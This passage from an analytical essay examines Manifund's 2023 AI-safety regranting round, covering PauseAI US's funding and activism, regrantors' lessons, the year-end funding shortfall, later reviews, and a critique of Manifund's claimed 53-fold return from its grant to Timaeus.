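Elmore later founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI. She wrote that her 2023 project had "evolved into the org". By November 2024 it had three full-time employees. One of them, Felix De Simone, had met with 16 congressional offices since August and planned to visit more than 50 others. PauseAI US (2024) reported that SFF had given it several smaller grants but nothing in its main round, so it had money only until the end of the year. Colbourn then donated a bitcoin, worth about $90,000.

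That donation made up most of the roughly $100,000 that PauseAI US raised through Manifund. By then Manifund was the group's fiscal sponsor, accepting tax-deductible donations on its behalf for a 5% fee until the group had its own 501(c)(3) status. This service was probably worth more to Elmore than the regrants had been. She had already quit her job, and Colbourn was already supporting her, when Becker gave his $2,500. Colbourn later gave 36 times as much. The small grants may have encouraged her, but there is little reason to think PauseAI US depended on them.

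By October 2026, PauseAI US had counted more than 50 local groups in 25 states, 194 meetings with lawmakers, and over 5,000 calls and emails to them. These figures measure activity, not whether any lawmaker changed their mind. In April, PauseAI US held its first national lobbying conference in Washington. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, by an attendee who had gone with some doubts, describes the group's strategy and message as more reasonable than expected.

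The same month, someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the attack brought new scrutiny to groups that oppose AI development.

PauseAI US also lost an ally in 2026, when the international PauseAI, a separate organization, publicly withdrew its endorsement. PauseAI said that attacks on people's character were incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence, and that a movement couldn't win by vilifying the people it needed to persuade. In the comments on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, some readers thought PauseAI had good reason to cut ties, while others argued that judging people's character is a normal and necessary part of ethics.

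Commenters also returned to the radical flank effect. One, who had interviewed Elmore, thought her harsh public judgments made it easier for him and others to speak more strongly. Another doubted this, saying abrasive moral condemnation hadn't worked very well in animal advocacy, which Elmore had used in 2023 as her example of outside pressure helping negotiators. A supporter of the theory cited a rough consensus among scholars but admitted a low opinion of the field's standards of evidence.

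The demand has spread beyond Elmore's organization, PauseAI US. On October 20, 2026, activists held a nationwide protest for a freeze on AI development, and KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered the rally outside OpenAI's headquarters. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United, Public Citizen and the Women's March among the partners, but not PauseAI US. The protest supports Elmore's view that people who aren't AI experts would take up a simple demand to stop, but it is much weaker evidence that her organizing persuaded them.

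### What Becker got wrong

When Becker became a regrantor, he thought his advantage was an unusually large professional network. He had run a selective fellowship and believed he was good at choosing people, so he planned to ask his contacts for names and pick the best. After the round, he wrote that he had been "pretty wrong" about this. Only the grant to Sadler came from asking his network for recommendations, and only the grant to Long came from private knowledge he would have had anyway.

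He wasn't sure why, but he had some guesses. Good leads seemed to come from talking to people in person, and 2023 had been an isolated year for him. His contacts also weren't in the habit of looking for new opportunities. The person who recommended Sadler had already funded Sadler as a regrantor elsewhere. And part of a $50,000 budget was too little to act on the tips he most wanted, such as a suggestion that a particular person should start a particular organization.

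Becker was happier with how he had used the money. He had been the first donor to nearly all of his projects, and he had left some promising ones, including Lawrence Chan's research, to regrantors who could judge them better. Having to defend his choices in public made him more careful than he had been with his own donations. (In 2025 he joined METR, where Chan had once worked.)

Becker still favored regranting but worried about giving each regrantor much more money. A regrantor hears about a limited number of projects and funds the best first, so the early grants look unusually strong. He expected the quality of later grants to fall faster than at a central fund with more applications to choose from.

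## How Manifund judged the round, and whether its figures hold

At the end of 2023, Manifund scored each of its own programs out of ten. It gave the regrantors with large budgets a 7 and those with small budgets an 8. It scored three other programs lower, giving the open call a 6, the donation program for Manifold's traders a 4, and an attempt to attach impact certificates to entries in someone else's essay contest a 2.

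### What the scores and totals rest on

By then Manifund had sent $2.06 million to 88 projects across all its programs. About $2.012 million went to 54 projects as grants, and about $45,000 went to the other 34 through impact certificates. Technical AI safety received $1.57 million, followed by science and technology ($118,000), AI governance ($112,000) and biosecurity ($97,000). A project could count in more than one category, so these figures overlap. Recipients had withdrawn only $1.62 million, which suggests that some of the money Manifund counted as sent was still in accounts on its site.

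The published totals don't quite match. The two regranting pools held $1.4 million and $400,000, and individual donors gave $95,000 to grants. Together that is $1.895 million, which is $117,000 less than the grants Manifund reported. Counting D's full $1.5 million instead of the $1.4 million pool reduces the gap to $17,000. The ten largest individual donors also gave $100,740 between them, more than the $95,000 Manifund reported for all forty. The list of ten may include money that people put into impact certificates. Neither discrepancy is large enough to change an assessment of the round.

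The scores mostly reflected how active and helpful the regrantors had been, because few projects had results yet. Manifund admitted that it found the quality of the grants very hard to judge, since it used regrantors because they knew more than it did. It still thought the quality was generally high, because almost every grant met at least one of three conditions: someone Manifund trusted, who had special knowledge of the project, had evaluated it; the money made a difference, if only by arriving sooner; or the grant was obviously good in the way a typical Long-Term Future Fund grant is.

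That test is easy to pass. Regrantors got their budgets because somebody trusted their judgment, so nearly any grant in a regrantor's own field meets the condition about trust. A grant that the Long-Term Future Fund would have made may well be good, but it gives donors no reason to fund regranting. Manifund asked readers whether they agreed with its assessment, but the only comment under the post is an automated summary.

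### The year-end rush

Manifund's worst failure was with D's money. In a comment during the round, Manifund wrote it had committed $670,000 of its initial $1.9 million and guessed it could productively give away $10 million by the end of the year. In its September application to Open Philanthropy, it reported only about $800,000 in commitments. Much of the money for the large budgets was still unspent two weeks before the end of the year. Then Hendrycks, Hubinger and Gleave recommended more in grants than the remaining money could cover. Manifund refused two grants it would have approved at any other time, and later apologized to both applicants.

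Manifund ran short because it had promised more than it had. Five budgets of up to about $400,000 could reach $2 million, but the pool was $1.4 million. Aschenbrenner spent his full $400,000, which left $1 million for four people whose limits totaled $1.6 million even before Manifund raised Hubinger's by $50,000. Airlines make the same bet when they overbook, and it usually works because some passengers don't turn up. Manifund also made this bet with the small budgets, and some of those regrantors did drop out, but the large regrantors did draw on their budgets, though late.

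Manifund had set a six-month deadline at the launch, and it later recognized that such a deadline encourages people to wait until the last week. It also doubted that the best opportunities had all appeared in December. More likely, the regrantors could have found somewhat better projects earlier in the year, or funded the same ones sooner. This was an embarrassing result, because Manifund had promoted the program as fast. But the late money wasn't necessarily wasted, since it probably included the WMDP grant, which Manifund now lists among its best.

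### D's verdict and the money for later rounds

D reviewed the grants in September 2023 and, by Manifund's account, thought they were somewhat better than expected. D was open to paying for another year, "pending other considerations". This is the only known verdict from the person who supplied most of the money. But D gave it before the rush, when Manifund had committed less than half of what it eventually granted.

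Manifund hasn't said whether D gave again. It has run the program every year since, and Manifund's *Where regrantors give* puts the total given at $5.1 million by mid-2026. About $1.9 million of that went out in the 2023 round and $2.0 million in the cycle that began in spring 2025, leaving roughly $1.2 million for the time between. Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Gleave, three of D's five nominees, made grants worth $550,000 in or around early 2025. Manifund had already sent out all of the 2023 money, so somebody must have refilled their budgets. D is the obvious candidate, but this is a guess.

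Manifund announced that it had raised $2.25 million for 2025, without naming the donors. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* describes the funders of its rounds only as external donors less involved in AI safety. It also invites people with at least $50,000 to give away to become regrantors with their own money.

Manifund applied lessons from D's round in 2025. It looked for regrantors who could spend at least five hours a month on the work, and it suggested grants of $5,000 to $50,000. None of D's nominees were among the first ten regrantors it announced. By mid-2026, the regrantors had spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget on 146 grants averaging about $14,000, which was much better than rushing to make grants in December.

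Manifund has since become more open to busy regrantors. It included all five of D's nominees in a 2026 list of people it would like as regrantors, and wrote that even quite busy people can do well, especially if their jobs bring them good opportunities. But it proposed budgets of $50,000 each, an eighth of the maximum D's nominees had in 2023.

### The 2025 review

Jesse Richardson's 2025 review used a stricter test than Manifund had applied in 2023. Richardson looked for young projects that needed money quickly, opportunities that Open Philanthropy might miss, and grants that relied on something the regrantor knew and the donor didn't. For instance, a donor could find out that Hubinger was a respected researcher, but not which of his mentees were ready to start something.

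Two of Richardson's three favorite grants, Timaeus and ChinaTalk, came from the 2023 round. The third was a later grant for a survey of AI safety research. He liked the ChinaTalk grant because he thought it filled a gap left by other philanthropists, who were nervous about China, partly for political reasons and partly because they lacked expertise. He wished the regrantors had been able to give more so that ChinaTalk could have grown sooner.

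He also named three grants he thought fitted the program less well. One was $200,000 from Aschenbrenner to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for a new benchmark. Epoch already had large funders and kept most of the details confidential, and Richardson worried that benchmarks like this could help companies make AI more powerful. Another was Hendrycks's $250,000 for a publishing project at his own center. The third was $100,000 from Gleave to SaferAI, a French group working on AI risk management, which Richardson feared was growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders. Gleave defended the grant, saying that SaferAI was one of very few policy groups to gain traction in the EU and that it couldn't take Open Philanthropy's money.

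None of these is a 2023 grant. Epoch AI's *Our funding* dates Aschenbrenner's money to January 2025, Richardson dates the SaferAI grant to February 2025, and Hendrycks's publishing project had launched two weeks before the review. So Richardson praised two grants from the 2023 round and criticized none, but he hadn't searched the round for failures. He described his views as low-confidence, and he worked for Manifund.

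The three criticized grants are connected to 2023 because people D had chosen made them. Manifund also approved all three. When it approved the money for Epoch, Chen commented on Manifund's *For tracking and predicting future AI progress to AGI* that the write-up was sparser than Manifund would like, but that Manifund deferred considerably to its regrantors.

In the 2025 review, Chen listed four warning signs these grants shared: the grant was for $100,000 or more, the recipient was an established organization with plenty of money, only one regrantor had backed it, and that regrantor was extremely busy. He compared such grants to adding money to a startup that has already raised a lot from professional investors, and wanted regrants to be more like the first small investment in a company nobody has noticed.

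By that standard, much of D's money doesn't look good. About $1.1 million of the roughly $1.2 million in D's main grants went to projects that received at least $100,000 from the large budgets. Apollo Research already had about $2 million, MATS was well known, and a single busy regrantor provided all the money for Perez's projects and for WMDP. Chen didn't think these signs ruled a grant out, and he was right, since Hubinger's $100,000 grant to Timaeus was also large and came from a busy regrantor.

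Chen also remembered regrantors holding off on funding Timaeus and Apollo in the hope that someone else would do it, although everyone thought both were obviously good. This makes it a little harder to believe that only Hubinger could have spotted Timaeus.

### Timaeus's later funding

Manifund's boldest claim about the round depends on what happened to Timaeus afterwards. Manifund (2026) reports that Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,200 from the regrantors and $455,000 from SFF later in the year. It also reports two Coefficient Giving grants in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. The smaller figure roughly matches *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025), in which Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of Coefficient Giving's recommendations, records two grants totaling $1,557,000 in January 2025. Hoogland also acknowledged support from the UK's AI Security Institute in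 Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026).

In June 2026, researchers from Timaeus and the institute's alignment team launched a nonprofit. *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) called it Sequent, its original name, but it soon became Resolution. Resolution wants to find principled reasons to believe that very powerful AI systems will be safe, and plans to automate much of the research. Four of its seven founders came from Timaeus and three from the institute, including Geoffrey Irving, to whom the research directors report. The founders wrote that working together had been one of the main reasons for the merger.

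Coefficient Giving then awarded Resolution up to $160 million. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* splits this into a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) calls this the funder's largest AI safety grant ever and describes Resolution as "a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving", but doesn't mention Timaeus.

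### The claim of a 53-fold return

Manifund asked what the regrantors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. It credited 20% of Resolution's grant to Timaeus and compared that with what Timaeus had raised in 2023:

0.20 × $160 million = $32 million

$32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

By this calculation, the regrantors' $143,200 would have grown to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund says it had regranted across all years.

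Manifund said it treated all the donations in a year as one funding round and assumed that Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself every year. If that share is constant, a company's value rises in proportion to the money it raises. A company that sells 10% of itself for $1 million is worth $10 million, and if it later sells 10% for $5 million, it is worth $50 million.

But Manifund didn't account for early investors' share of a company shrinking whenever it issues new shares to raise money. If each yearly round sold 20% of the company, the 2023 donors would keep 80% of their original stake after the 2024 round, 64% after 2025 and about 51% after 2026. That would cut the return from 53 times to about 27.

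Only the top row of the table below is Manifund's own result. The others use the same method with different inputs.

| Assumption | Return | Value of the $143,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's calculation | 53 times | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets half the credit | 133 times | $19.1 million |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | 27 times | $3.8 million |
| Only the $108 million base counts | 36 times | $5.2 million |
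| Each yearly round sells 20% | 27 times | $3.9 million |
| Only the base counts, and each round sells 20% | 18 times | $2.6 million |

The claim that this one grant pays for the whole program is therefore fragile. It fails if Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit, or if each round sells more than about 12%. If only the base counts, the regrantors' stake comes to $5.16 million, just short of the $5.2 million. The grant is still worth more, in every row, than the roughly $1.9 million that regrantors gave away in 2023.

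Nobody can say with confidence how much credit Timaeus should get, because that depends on how much less Coefficient Giving would have given if Timaeus had never existed. Manifund called its figure of 20% conservative, and a count of founders would put the share above half. But Irving might have started a similar organization with other theorists and raised nearly as much.

The size of the grant also reflects how much money had come into the field. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety and related work in 2024 and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times as much. Dividing Manifund's return by six leaves a return of about nine times, or $1.3 million, which is less than the 2023 round cost. This correction is crude, and startup investors also keep their gains from a rising market. But a donor judging whether Hubinger chose well should care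 how Timaeus did compared with the rest of the field.

A deeper problem with treating money raised as a return is that a grant is a cost, which the funder pays in the hope of getting useful research. When investors pay more for a startup's shares, by contrast, they expect profits, and early investors can sell to them. If Resolution spent $160 million and discovered nothing, Manifund's method would still show a return of 53 times. Resolution describes its research as a set of bets "all of which could fail".

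The method also doesn't measure what the regrantors changed. It multiplies SFF's $455,000 by the same 53 as their money, which makes it worth about $24 million now, even though SFF gave after the regrantors had taken the first risk. The team had already applied to SFF when it posted its proposal on Manifund. If Richardson is right that the later money would probably have come anyway, the regrantors gave Timaeus a few months' head start and some security. That could be worth a lot for $143,200, but it isn't a share of Resolution's grant.

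Manifund also makes a separate argument for the head start, citing AI 2040, a forecast in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead when it fully automates AI research. Manifund concludes that helping a safety project start three months earlier is very valuable. Three months might matter enormously at that point, but it doesn't follow that three months in 2023 mattered as much, unless the early start meant that Timaeus would still be months further along by then.

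Manifund had an interest in reporting a high return. It repeated the 53-fold figure in an appeal for $2 million to $5 million for its 2026 round, and asked donors to put 5% toward its own operations. It chose the other successes in the appeal partly from a ranking by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. One was Apollo, for which Manifund estimated a return of about tenfold, based on a funding round that it guessed was worth $20 million. Selecting successes afterwards is reasonable if a few are supposed to make up for all the other grants, but it provides little evidence about how the typical grant performed.

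Nobody outside Manifund seems to have published an assessment of the round as a whole. Manifund (2026) posted the Timaeus calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum, but none of the commenters checked it. One reader suggested that a large funder's grant should include money to repay the small funders who had backed the project first. Small funders would then have a reason to support projects that Coefficient Giving was likely to fund later, instead of saving their money. Chen replied that he would like any early donor to an excellent project to be eligible for repayment.
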